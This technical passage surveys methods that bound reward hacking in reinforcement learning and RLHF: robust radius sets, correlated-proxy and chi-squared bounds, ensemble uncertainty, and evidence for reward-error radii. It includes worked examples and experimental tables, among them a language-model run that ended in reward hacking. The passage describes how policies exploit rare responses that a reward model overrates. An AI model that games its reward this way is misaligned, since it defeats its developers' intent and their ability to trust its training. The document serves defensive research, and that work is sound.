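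The size of the angle was also a weak predictor of how far true reward fell, accounting for only 8 percent of the variation in a separate set of random environments.

These results also assume that the radius equals the actual angle between the two rewards, which a developer wouldn't know. Suppose the true reward in the three-action example tilts 45° towards action 2, but the developer sets the radius to 20°. Training runs to action 1 and ends with 0.30 instead of 0.47, as it would have without the rule. Every radius below 30° gives this result, and every radius from just above 30° up to 90° gives full protection. Slightly underestimating the radius can therefore remove all of the protection or none of it, depending on where the corners of the polytope are.

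Treating the stop as a signal to collect more information can reduce the loss from stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues propose training until the rule blocks the next step, using a resource-intensive evaluation of the true reward to obtain a better learned reward and a smaller radius, then resuming training. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward if the radius eventually shrinks to zero. It seems more useful than a single early stop because it uses these evaluations only when plausible rewards disagree about what to do next. It remains a theoretical proposal, and it requires each new radius to be a valid upper bound.

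### A guarantee relative to a reference policy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same geometry in a method designed for neural networks. Its set contains every reward function that has a given correlation r with the learned reward, with each state-action pair weighted by how often a reference policy visits it. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°.

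First they rescale the learned reward so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. If m is its average under the new policy, training maximises

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. It equals the squared length of the change in occupancy measure, with each state-action pair weighted as just described. The part of this change along the learned reward has squared length m², so by Pythagoras' theorem the second square root is the length of the part perpendicular to the learned reward.

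With r = cos θ, this is the same worst-case objective as in Karwowski and colleagues, except that the weights differ and the reference policy is the zero point. If the reference policy in the three-action example is uniform, a correlation of 0.71 also gives the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0).

Liu and colleagues prove that this quantity is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on the reference policy under any true reward in the set, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. A positive bound therefore rules out reward hacking, defined as doing worse than the reference policy, but it does not give the loss as a share of the true reward's range. Without a canonicalisation step, the correlation also changes with potential shaping. Two equivalent rewards can thus have a low correlation, and the set may exclude a harmless reshaping of the learned reward.

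The guarantee holds only if the new policy never takes an action in a state where the reference policy never takes it. Correlation under the reference policy does not constrain the reward for such actions, so their true reward could be arbitrarily bad. To estimate the divergence, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and found that it needed much more training than earlier work had given it. Some policies still took actions that the reference policy never took. Liu and colleagues excluded those episodes when calculating worst-case returns and reported separately how often such actions occurred. The network detected no such actions in two environments, but Liu and colleagues think it may have missed them.

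They tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small grid world and a language-model task. It had better worst-case returns than ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), a 2025 method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. ORPO penalises the full distance from the reference policy, including the part in the direction of the learned reward. ORPO also gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, though Liu and colleagues consider its worst-case guarantee weak.

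The comparison favours the new method because the method is scored on the quantity it optimises. Its returns under the benchmarks' true rewards were competitive with those of the baselines, so the extra protection did not appear to reduce returns much there.

A more important weakness is how Liu and colleagues chose the correlation r. They trained policies with several values of r and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose, which correspond to angles of about 73° and 26°. This procedure selects a set of rewards over which a good guarantee is possible, but it provides no evidence that the true reward is in that set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no principled way to choose r.

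### Lowering rewards that seem unreliable

Other recent methods use no radius and instead lower the learned reward wherever it seems uncertain. A common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Developers have combined the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

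Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three are versions of one formula:

effective reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−score/β))

The formula describes a contest with an adversary who can shift probability towards the lowest scores but incurs a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from the ensemble's distribution. As β grows, the formula approaches the average score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals their average minus their variance divided by 2β.

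For instance, suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. The average is 0.8. The effective reward is 0.70 with β = 1 and 0.16 with β = 0.1. The variance formula gives 0.71 with β = 1, which is close, but −0.09 with β = 0.1, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that nothing in the ensemble justifies a value that low.

The adversary can only use scores that some model in the ensemble gives, so if all ten models overrate a response in the same way, the effective reward is just as inflated. A policy's value under the lowest scores is a lower bound on its value under each model in the ensemble, but the ensemble may not include anything close to the true reward. The bound also doesn't cover the policy's improvement over the reference policy, which could still be negative under some of the models.

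Hahami and colleagues derive the formula without testing it, and say that it is only as informative as the uncertainty estimates behind it. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent. Using more models would reduce the error but take more compute for training and scoring. As an alternative that needs less compute, they suggest estimating uncertainty from the last layer of a single model. They also cite experiments in which taking the lowest score did worse than taking the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

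In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives the reward less weight during training as disagreement grows. The method combines disagreement between several networks that estimate the long-term value of each action with disagreement between people who rate the same behaviour. Singha proves that training still converges to a single solution, but convergence does not bound the loss of true reward.

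Such a bound would need the further assumption that the error in the learned reward is, on average, no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement. Singha states this assumption but doesn't make it precise. A guarantee would need the function to be specified, because it defines the set of plausible true rewards that the guarantee would cover, with a separate margin of error for each state and action.

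The assumption could easily fail in the cases that matter most. All the value networks learn from the same reward signal, so after enough training they may assign similar values to an action that exploits a fault in it. Raters who share a misconception would also agree with each other. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward hacking incidents in grid worlds, and also tested the method on simulated walking robots. But the ratings came from three synthetic annotators, so the experiments don't show whether disagreement between real people would reveal the same faults.

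## Finding evidence for the radius

A radius is a factual claim about what people want, and every guarantee above depends on it. A developer could try to support that claim with a trusted evaluation of the true reward, agreement between several reward models, low error on test data, or statistical theory. All four depend on assumptions about the people who supplied the data. The worked examples below are original unless the text names a source.

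### Comparing with a trusted reward

Suppose a developer can evaluate the true reward T, but only at great expense, for example by asking a panel of experts. Gleave and colleagues suggest paying this cost once. The developer queries T a limited number of times and uses the answers to infer a substitute P that is within ε of T. The triangle inequality then bounds the distance from any learned reward L to the true one:

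d(L, T) ≤ d(L, P) + ε

If P is within 5° of T and L is 8° from P, then L is within 13° of T. The same reasoning works for any pseudometric, including EPIC and STARC metrics. Gleave and colleagues had benchmarks in mind, where one carefully built P can be used to test many learned rewards.

The argument helps less with a single learned reward. The bound can't fall below ε even if L and P are identical. A developer who has P could also train on it directly, with a radius of 5° instead of 13°. Keeping P only for comparison makes sense mainly if it is too slow to run during training.

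The inequality also assumes a value for ε, and queries can't limit the error on kinds of transition they never include. A person steps in front of the delivery robot in 1 percent of episodes, so a random sample of 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no such encounter. If encounters happened once in a million episodes, the experts would have to review about three million for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Poor coverage also explains why the Mirage reward came out only 0.017 from the true one. Estimation noise has the opposite effect of inflating the distance, as when the Reacher estimate put two equivalent rewards 0.897 apart. If all the experts overlook the same thing, ε measures the distance to their judgement rather than to the true reward.

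In a small environment, scoring whole policies could in principle reduce ε to zero. Value is linear on the occupancy polytope, so if the polytope has d dimensions, the exact values of d + 1 suitably chosen policies determine the value of every other policy. Three policies are enough in the three-action example, and 97 are enough in an environment with 32 states and 4 actions.

But the values have to be accurate and the policies have to differ a lot. If the only difference between two policies is that one percentage point of probability shifts from one action to another, an error of 0.01 in the difference between their values becomes an error of 1 in the difference between the two actions' rewards. To learn how bad a dangerous action is, the developer would have to run policies that take it fairly often, or find a way to evaluate such policies without running them.

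### Agreement between reward models

Without a trusted reward, developers can still compare learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models trained with different methods or data into clusters. They expect larger clusters to be correct more often, since several methods produced similar rewards. They also suggest that examining one model in a cluster with interpretability methods could give some assurance about the others, because of the regret bound.

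Agreement between models is worth taking seriously because, in 96 dimensions, two unrelated rewards are nearly always within about 12° of perpendicular. Two models only 10° apart must therefore have something in common. Both may be close to the truth, but they may also have learned from the same raters, or their networks may share a design flaw.

Suppose the true reward has length 1 and every model equals the true reward plus a shared error of length 0.5 and an individual error of length 0.1, with the true reward and all the errors perpendicular to each other. Any two models are then about 7° apart, while each is 27° from the true reward. Averaging very many models removes the individual errors, but the average is still 26.6° from the true reward. A developer who used the spread of the models as the radius would choose 7° and exclude the true reward.

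If two reward models are 30° apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 15° or more from the true reward. Comparing models can therefore show that a proposed radius is too small for at least one of them, but not that it is large enough.

### Low error on test data

The evidence developers most often have is a reward model's error on data it wasn't trained on. Low error limits regret if the data cover every transition well enough. Let ε now be the expected absolute error under the data distribution, and let p be the probability of the rarest transition. For a single decision, any change of policy that doesn't lower the learned reward loses at most ε/p in true reward. The loss can't exceed the error on an action the policy gives up plus the error on an action it takes up, and both errors contribute to the same ε. With many decisions, the bound is 1/(1 − γ) times as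 large.

If 100 actions are equally common in the data and their true rewards run from 0 to 1, an expected error of 0.001 limits the loss to 10 percent of the range. Real data are rarely so even. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. It also shows that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

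For example, suppose a warehouse vehicle can take any of 100 routes. The true reward is 1 for the 50 good routes and 0 for the 50 bad ones, one of which crosses a loading dock where people work. Human drivers take the dock route on 1 trip in 10,000 and the other routes equally often. The learned reward is correct for the other 99 routes but gives the dock route 1.1.

The expected error is only 0.00011, and the chance that the learned reward ranks two randomly drawn recorded trips in the wrong order is at most 0.02 percent. Yet a fully trained policy takes the dock route on every trip, which gives a normalised regret of 100 percent. To rule out that regret, the expected error would have to be below 0.0001, the probability of the dock route. For any lower error, a rarer route would give the same result.

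The data in this example are realistic because skilled drivers avoid dangerous routes, so recorded behaviour contains the least information about some of the actions with the worst consequences. The two rewards are only 1.3° apart when routes are weighted by how often drivers take them, but 12.5° apart when all routes count equally. Their range-based distance is 1.09.

### What regularisation changes

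Developers often regularise training by maximising the expected learned reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from those of a reference policy. Under the best policy for this objective, each action's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(L/β), where L is the action's learned reward. *Generalisation* from test data then depends on β. The table shows the result for the warehouse vehicle, with the human drivers as the reference policy.

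| β | Trips on good routes | Trips on the dock route |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 81% |

Regularisation works very well here at β = 0.1, but a developer can't identify this value without knowing how far the learned reward overrates the dock route. Suppose drivers take that route once in a million trips and the learned reward gives it 2.3. The expected error falls to 0.0000023, but with β = 0.1 the policy now takes the dock route on nearly half of its trips. As a route gets rarer, the overestimate needed to outweigh the penalty grows only logarithmically, so its contribution to expected error keeps shrinking.

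Capping the learned reward prevents this. If the learned rewards span at most 1.1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(1.1/β). This limit is 3 at β = 1, which would be a useful guarantee, but about 60,000 at β = 0.1. The stronger penalty, β = 1, also gives up much of the possible improvement, with only 73 percent of trips using good routes.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that ordinary prediction error doesn't suit the purpose of reward modelling. Training exponentiates the learned reward, so the relevant error gives far more weight to responses with high learned rewards. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, bounds the error under the trained policy using the error on the training distribution and a coefficient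 for how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

A version of this bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its coefficient is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the data's. At β = 0.01 the coefficient for the vehicle is about 81. The root mean square error is 0.011, so the bound is 0.89, which is exactly how much the learned reward overestimates the policy's average trip. This kind of bound applies to one policy at a time and doesn't need a ball, but it requires the policy to avoid anything with zero probability in the data.

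One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example by how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the policy that generated the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides error bounds for reward models trained this way. For the vehicle at β = 0.01, a recorded trip across the dock would get a weight of about 8,100. A sample of 10,000 trips contains one such trip on average and has a 37 percent chance of containing none, so the weighted estimate would depend on a few examples or miss the problem entirely.

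### Convergence rates and the norms they use

Statistical theory can bound the error from the amount of data, before anyone measures it. Many reward models learn from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the reward of A minus the reward of B. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88 percent. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data can reveal only differences between rewards.

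This does no harm for a single decision, because adding the same amount to every response to a question changes neither the comparisons nor the order of policies. Rewards that differ only in this way are therefore at STARC distance zero from each other.

A recent result by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, comes close to providing a radius. They study single decisions in varying contexts, with numerical scores for several actions in each context. One of their methods fits the differences between scores in the same context. For a finite list of candidate reward functions, its squared error is at most

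(8/3) · [7F²/Nₓ + (12σ² + 8FR)/N] · ln(2M/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Nₓ is the number of contexts, N the number of scored actions, and M the number of candidates. F limits the size of the candidates' values, R limits the size of the scores, and σ² limits the variance of the noise in them. The error is an average over the reference policy's actions, after subtracting each reward's average in each context.

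That subtraction is the VAL canonicalisation for a single decision, so the bound converts into a radius. If the root-mean-square error is at most e and the centred learned reward has root-mean-square length m, the angle between the two rewards is at most arcsin(e/m). Suppose there are 100,000 contexts with two scored actions each and a million candidates, with F = R = 1, σ² = 0.25 and δ = 0.05. The squared error is then at most 0.0058. With a learned reward of length 0.5, the radius is 8.8°, and 100 times as much data would reduce it to 0.9°.

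This angle weights actions by how often the reference policy takes them. It is a STARC metric if the policy takes every action with positive probability, but its constant U can be very large. The faulty warehouse reward is only 1.3° from the true one by this measure, well inside a ball of 8.8°. The root mean square error would have to be below 0.01 to rule out the dock route scoring as highly as the good routes, which would require nearly six million contexts under the same assumptions. Lee and colleagues also rely on coverage assumptions to turn their error bounds into regret bounds.

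The other method fits each score directly. If scores shift from one context to another in a way that the candidates can't represent, its error bound includes a term that more data doesn't remove. Fitting the differences between scores within a context cancels these shifts, but not a bias that affects some actions more than others. The theorem also assumes that at least one candidate correctly describes how actions differ.

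A bound on unweighted L2 error would be more useful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows how to convert such a bound into a distance, defined as half the L2 distance between standardised rewards. For a learned reward of projected length 2 and an L2 error of at most 0.2, the conversion gives about 0.10. The correct figure is 0.05, because the angle between the standardised rewards is at most 5.7°. The proof omits the half in the metric, which makes the radius twice as large as necessary but still safe. An unweighted error bound is hard to obtain, because it has to include transitions that the data hardly contain.

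Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove that no method can do much better when the model is correct and the environment is deterministic.

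They measure this error in the Hessian norm, which weights each direction by the curvature of the training loss. For a single decision, the squared norm of an error is the error's variance under the expert's policy divided by β, a constant that sets how random the expert is. If the true reward in the three-action example is (1, 0, −1) and β is 0.25, the expert takes action 1 about 98.2 percent of the time, action 2 about 1.8 percent, and action 3 about 0.03 percent.

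The rewards (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) are both 30° from the true one, but their errors in the squared Hessian norm are 0.072 and 0.0013, respectively. Since the bound falls in proportion to 1/n, excluding (1, 0, 0), which is wrong about action 3, takes about 55 times as many demonstrations as excluding (1, 1, 0). Converting the bound into an angle that treats all actions equally requires dividing by the smallest curvature in any direction that matters, which can be close to zero when experts almost never make certain choices.

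Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't assume that the expert follows their model. If the expert doesn't, the estimate still converges to the reward that fits best within the model, but that reward may be far from the true one.

### A floor that more data cannot lower

Even with unlimited data, several rewards may explain the observations equally well, in which case the true reward is only partially identifiable. If two of these rewards are a distance D apart, any learned reward is at least D/2 from one of them, so a radius smaller than D/2 around the learned reward may exclude the true reward.

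The height of this floor depends on how people behave. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-term value, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much value it loses. Skalse proves that two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so the floor in STARC distance is zero. The floor is also zero under the maximal causal entropy model, in which people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

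A perfect expert reveals much less. If an expert in the three-action example always takes action 1, the data don't show whether action 2 is better than action 3. The rewards that fit cover 120° of the circle, so even a learned reward in the middle of this arc needs a radius of 60°. If the algorithm learns (1, 0, −1) instead, the radius has to be 90°. With 100 actions, the best choice of learned reward still needs a radius of more than 89°.

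However, as Skalse notes, an expert who treats actions 1 and 2 as equally good and never takes action 3 reveals the whole order of policies. Where ambiguity remains, it does no harm if training reaches the optimum in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the expert's behavior have the same optimal policies. The STARC radius has to be large only because it also covers the policies that training passes through before it reaches the optimum.

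The minimum radius is much larger if the agent will operate in a different environment from the one in which people gave the demonstrations. Skalse proves that if the transition function differs, even for a single state and action, some rewards that fit the data equally well are as far apart as the metric allows. This holds for any model of behaviour that is invariant to S′-redistribution, which includes all the usual ones. Changing the discount factor has the same effect for any model that is invariant to potential shaping, if actions affect where the agent goes.

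In the button example, a coin chooses the room, so a person's choices can't reveal which room they prefer. If a door replaces the coin, two rewards that swap the rooms' values are more than 179° apart.

### Wrong assumptions about people

The results for Boltzmann-rational behaviour assume that people behave that way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* calculates how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if they don't. In its metric, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, although the paper describes rewards at that distance as nearly perpendicular.

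Some mistakes are harmless. If an algorithm assumes the wrong amount of randomness in Boltzmann-rational behaviour, it learns a reward on the wrong scale but still orders policies correctly. In general, for the inferred reward to be within ε of the true one, a person must act as the assumed model would with some reward within ε of the true one. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0.2, −1.2), but out of habit a person acts as if they were Boltzmann-rational with reward (1, 0, −1). The inferred reward will always be 9° off. To get a radius from this condition, a developer would need to know how far people's habits depart from their real preferences.

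A mistake about discounting can do much more damage. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, no radius below 0.5 is safe for every possible true reward. The same holds if the algorithm assumes the wrong transition function.

Suppose an agent can go from a start state to a goal directly or through a middle state, and we add 0.99x to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel for someone with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a factor of 0.98 the longer path gains 0.01x, and a large enough x makes it the better path. An algorithm that assumes the wrong factor can't distinguish people who take the longer path because of such a term from people who really prefer it.

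Small mistakes matter less if the true reward can't contain very large terms of this kind. Shifting the choice by 1 requires x = 100 here, and x = 10,000 if the two discount factors differ by only 0.0001. If x can't exceed 10, the shift is at most 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The paper suggests restricting the set of possible rewards in a way like this, but warns that the true reward has to remain in the set. The evidence for the radius would then include evidence for that restriction.

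Some error in the discount factor seems unavoidable. The paper notes that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary widely. Skalse also cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which no constant discount factor can reproduce.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, some rewards with nearly opposite policy orders lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with the reward (0.01, 0, −0.01) chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 percent. The opposite reward swaps the first and last probabilities. It would take about 40,000 observed choices to tell which reward is correct with 95 percent confidence, and a slight habit of choosing one action could reverse the conclusion.

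Requiring the true reward to have a minimum size doesn't help, because part of the reward can be large without affecting choices. Adding 100 to every action's reward makes both rewards large and leaves behaviour the same. A minimum on the size of the centred reward would exclude this case, but very large centred rewards can also be hard to distinguish from behaviour. Someone with the reward (10, 0, −10) and someone with (10, −10, 0) would both take action 1 more than 99.99 percent of the time, although their rewards are 60° apart. A usable radius would need both a lower and an upper limit on the size of the centred reward, as well as an accurate model of people's mistakes.

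| Source of evidence | What it bounds | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reward | Distance from the learned reward to the true one, by the triangle inequality | A known bound on the trusted reward's own error | Queries miss rare situations, or the experts share a mistake |
| Agreement between models | The spread of the models; disagreement gives a minimum radius for at least one of them | Errors are independent, if agreement is to count as accuracy | Shared data, raters or design flaws move all models the same way |
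| Low test error | Average error on the test distribution | Enough data on every action that training might favour | Training favours a rare action that the model overrates |
| Low test error with a KL penalty | Error under policies close to the reference policy | A strong enough penalty, and a cap on the learned reward | A large error on a rare action outweighs the penalty |
| Convergence rates | Error weighted by the reference policy's actions or by the curvature of the loss | A correct model, and a minimum frequency or curvature to obtain an unweighted radius | Rare choices count for little, or the estimate converges to the wrong reward |
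| Model of human behaviour | Distance between rewards that fit the same behaviour | The right kind of mistakes, discount factor and dynamics | Small errors in the assumptions can allow angles of 60° or more |

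## Applying the method to language-model reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often fine-tune the model on written demonstrations, train a reward model on people's comparisons of its responses, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of learning from human feedback, developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single score. The calculations below are original except where cited.

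### Prompts, responses and tokens

Most training methods treat a response as a single decision, where the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode then ends. Since there is no next state, shaping only subtracts Φ(prompt) from the reward. The harmless changes are therefore positive scaling and adding a constant that can differ between prompts. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt depend only on differences in reward, so two reward models trained on the same data may have different constants.

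The scaling factor has to be the same for all prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are about medicine and half about cooking, and we multiply the rewards for cooking by 10. The best response to each prompt stays the same, but a policy change that originally lost 1 point on medicine and gained 0.5 on cooking goes from an overall loss to an overall gain.

Some reward functions give a separate reward for each token. The state is then the text so far, the action is the next token, and shaping matters again. Suppose one function gives the three tokens of a response rewards of 0, 0 and 1, while another gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With no discounting, a potential of 0.2 after the first token, 0.5 after the second and 0 at the end turns the first set of rewards into the second. Such a potential always exists when the totals match, because each text has only one history and the potential can equal the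 difference accumulated so far. The simplest way to compare two such functions is to compare their total rewards for each response.

If the model talks with a user or calls software tools, their replies make the next state random. Redistributing reward across the possible next states then matters too, and the distance depends on how users and tools behave.

### Canonicalising scores for text

EPIC's canonical form uses two independently drawn states. For token-level rewards, this means scoring transitions that cannot occur, such as turning half a recipe into half a legal contract by adding one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding a token to a nine-token text can produce only one in about 2 × 10⁴² of the possible ten-token texts. The reward model's scores for the impossible transitions are arbitrary.

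Scoring whole responses removes the impossible transitions, but EPIC then draws the response independently of the prompt, so it might pair a question about tax with a pasta recipe. Subtracting the average score over such pairs cancels the constant for each prompt. However, nearly all the pairs in the comparison are off-topic, so EPIC could assign a large distance to two reward models that agree on every sensible response.

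Value-adjusted levelling suits text much better. For a single decision, it subtracts the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Sampling a few responses and averaging their scores gives an estimate, without the value network that probably distorted the Reacher test. Two responses per prompt are enough, because the difference between their scores already cancels the constant. If ΔL and ΔT are the differences in learned and true reward, then

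cos θ = Σ ΔL·ΔT / √(Σ ΔL² · Σ ΔT²)

where the sums run over prompts. With enough prompts, θ approaches the angle between the two canonical rewards, weighted by how often the reference policy gives each response. For 10,000 prompts, this takes 20,000 responses, each scored by both reward functions.

Correlating all the scores without this step can be misleading. Suppose 99 percent of the variance in both rewards comes from differences between prompts, on which the rewards agree, and the rewards rank the responses to each prompt in opposite orders. The overall correlation is 0.98 and the Pearson distance is 0.1. But the policy doesn't choose its prompts, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The differences ΔL and ΔT always have opposite signs, which gives the correct angle of 180°.

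### What a rare response can hide

Weighting by the reference policy avoids nonsense but hides errors on rare responses, as with the dock route in the warehouse example. Suppose the learned and true rewards both have a standard deviation of about 1 and agree except on a group of responses with a total probability of one in a million. On those responses, the learned reward averages 0, as it does elsewhere, and the true reward is 10 lower.

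The mean squared difference between the rewards is 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. Their correlation is 0.99995, the Pearson distance is about 0.005, and the angle is about 0.6°. Yet a policy that gives only those responses gets the same learned reward as the reference policy and a true reward 10 standard deviations lower.

That policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which is only 0.07 nats per token for a 200-token response. A developer who measured the distance would probably not detect even the 0.005, because a sample of 20,000 responses has a 2 percent chance of including one from the group, and without one the measured distance is zero.

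The weighted angle is still a STARC metric if responses have a maximum length and each has positive probability, but its constant U is far too large to be useful.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A useful bound has to include how far the new policy π is from the reference policy π₀. Put the two rewards on a common scale, subtract each prompt's average, and let e = L − T be the error of the learned reward. Then

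J_T(π₀) − J_T(π) = [J_L(π₀) − J_L(π)] + Σ (π − π₀)·e

where the sum runs over responses and averages over prompts. The bracket cannot be positive if the learned reward doesn't fall. To bound the sum, write each term as √π₀·e multiplied by (π − π₀)/√π₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

loss of true reward ≤ ε · √χ²

Here ε is the root mean square error under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (π − π₀)²/π₀. In the rare-response example, ε is 0.01 and √χ² is about 1,000, so the bound is 10, equal to the loss.

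KL divergence cannot replace χ² in this bound because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. Training with a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its score, whereas with a χ² penalty the multiplier is proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose ordinary responses have normally distributed scores, and the rare group scores 6 under the learned reward and −4 under the true one. The Pearson distance is still 0.005. The table compares the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.3 to the best policy under a χ² penalty whose strength is set so that both policies average a learned reward of 3.3 on ordinary responses.

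| | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the overrated responses | 65% | 0.4% |
| Gain in learned reward | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| √χ² | about 660 | about 26 |
| Guaranteed change in true reward | −1.5 | 3.1 |
| Actual change in true reward | −1.4 | 3.3 |

The guaranteed change is the gain in learned reward minus ε√χ², and it holds for every true reward with an error of at most 0.01. A developer who knew ε could therefore tell that the second policy was better without knowing which responses the reward model overrated.

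Long responses make this much harder. If each token independently contributes a χ² divergence of 0.01, a response of n tokens has a divergence of 1.01ⁿ − 1, which is about 6 for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. KL divergence grows only in proportion to length. For long responses, the bound may therefore rule out nothing, even if the policy hardly changes the probability of any single token.

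### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build a definition of reward hacking on the same inequality. They argue that designers choose a reward because it seems to track their aims in familiar behaviour. They call a learned reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

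Let m be the policy's gain in learned reward, in standard deviations of that reward. The theorem states that the change in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

(1/r) · [m − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof standardises both rewards and applies Cauchy–Schwarz to L − rT, whose variance is 1 − r². As with the later bound by Liu, Sun and Zheng, the policy must never give a response that the reference policy never gives. (Their bound is the exact worst case over the same set of rewards, so it is never weaker.)

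To illustrate the scale, suppose the learned reward is normally distributed and the new policy keeps only the reference policy's highest-scoring responses. The last two columns give the theorem's lower bound on the change in true reward.

| Responses kept | KL divergence | √χ² | Gain in learned reward | Bound, r = 0.99 | Bound, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
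| Best tenth | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| Best hundredth | 4.6 | 9.9 | 2.67 | 1.27 | −1.86 |
| Best thousandth | 6.9 | 31.6 | 3.37 | −1.10 | −11.57 |

The guaranteed improvement rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. If the reward model has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, a developer can be sure of an improvement when keeping the highest-scoring tenth of responses, but not when keeping only the highest-scoring hundredth.

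Laidlaw and colleagues also show that r is at least 1 − δ if the mean squared prediction error under the reference policy is at most a fraction δ of the true reward's variance. The last step of their proof gives a stronger bound, r ≥ √(1 − δ). When the error is 10 percent of the variance, the stronger bound raises the guaranteed correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the coefficient of √χ² inside the brackets from 0.44 to 0.32.

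For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. They also compute the correlation by subtracting one overall average instead of an average for each prompt. In the example with an overall correlation of 0.98 and opposite rankings, the theorem remains true but can never certify an improvement. It subtracts 0.2√χ² from the gain m, which is at most 0.1√χ² because the standard deviation within prompts is only a tenth of the overall standard deviation.

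### The experiments in *Correlated Proxies*

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments, with penalties on either the action probabilities or the occupancy measure. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs at the best penalty strength. The occupancy column uses the frequencies of state-action pairs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | χ², occupancy |
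|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions |

In the language-model task, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the learned reward came from a model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack this larger model too with enough optimisation, so they did not train one directly on it. The experiment therefore measures agreement with a better reward model, which may differ from what people want.

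Both penalties prevented the collapse from 16.37 to 9.16, but neither raised the reward much above that of the reference policy. Their medians differ by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The χ² penalty was more reliable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the χ² policies' responses won against the reference policy's 52 to 54 percent of the time. The KL policies' win rates ranged from 12 to 54 percent, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

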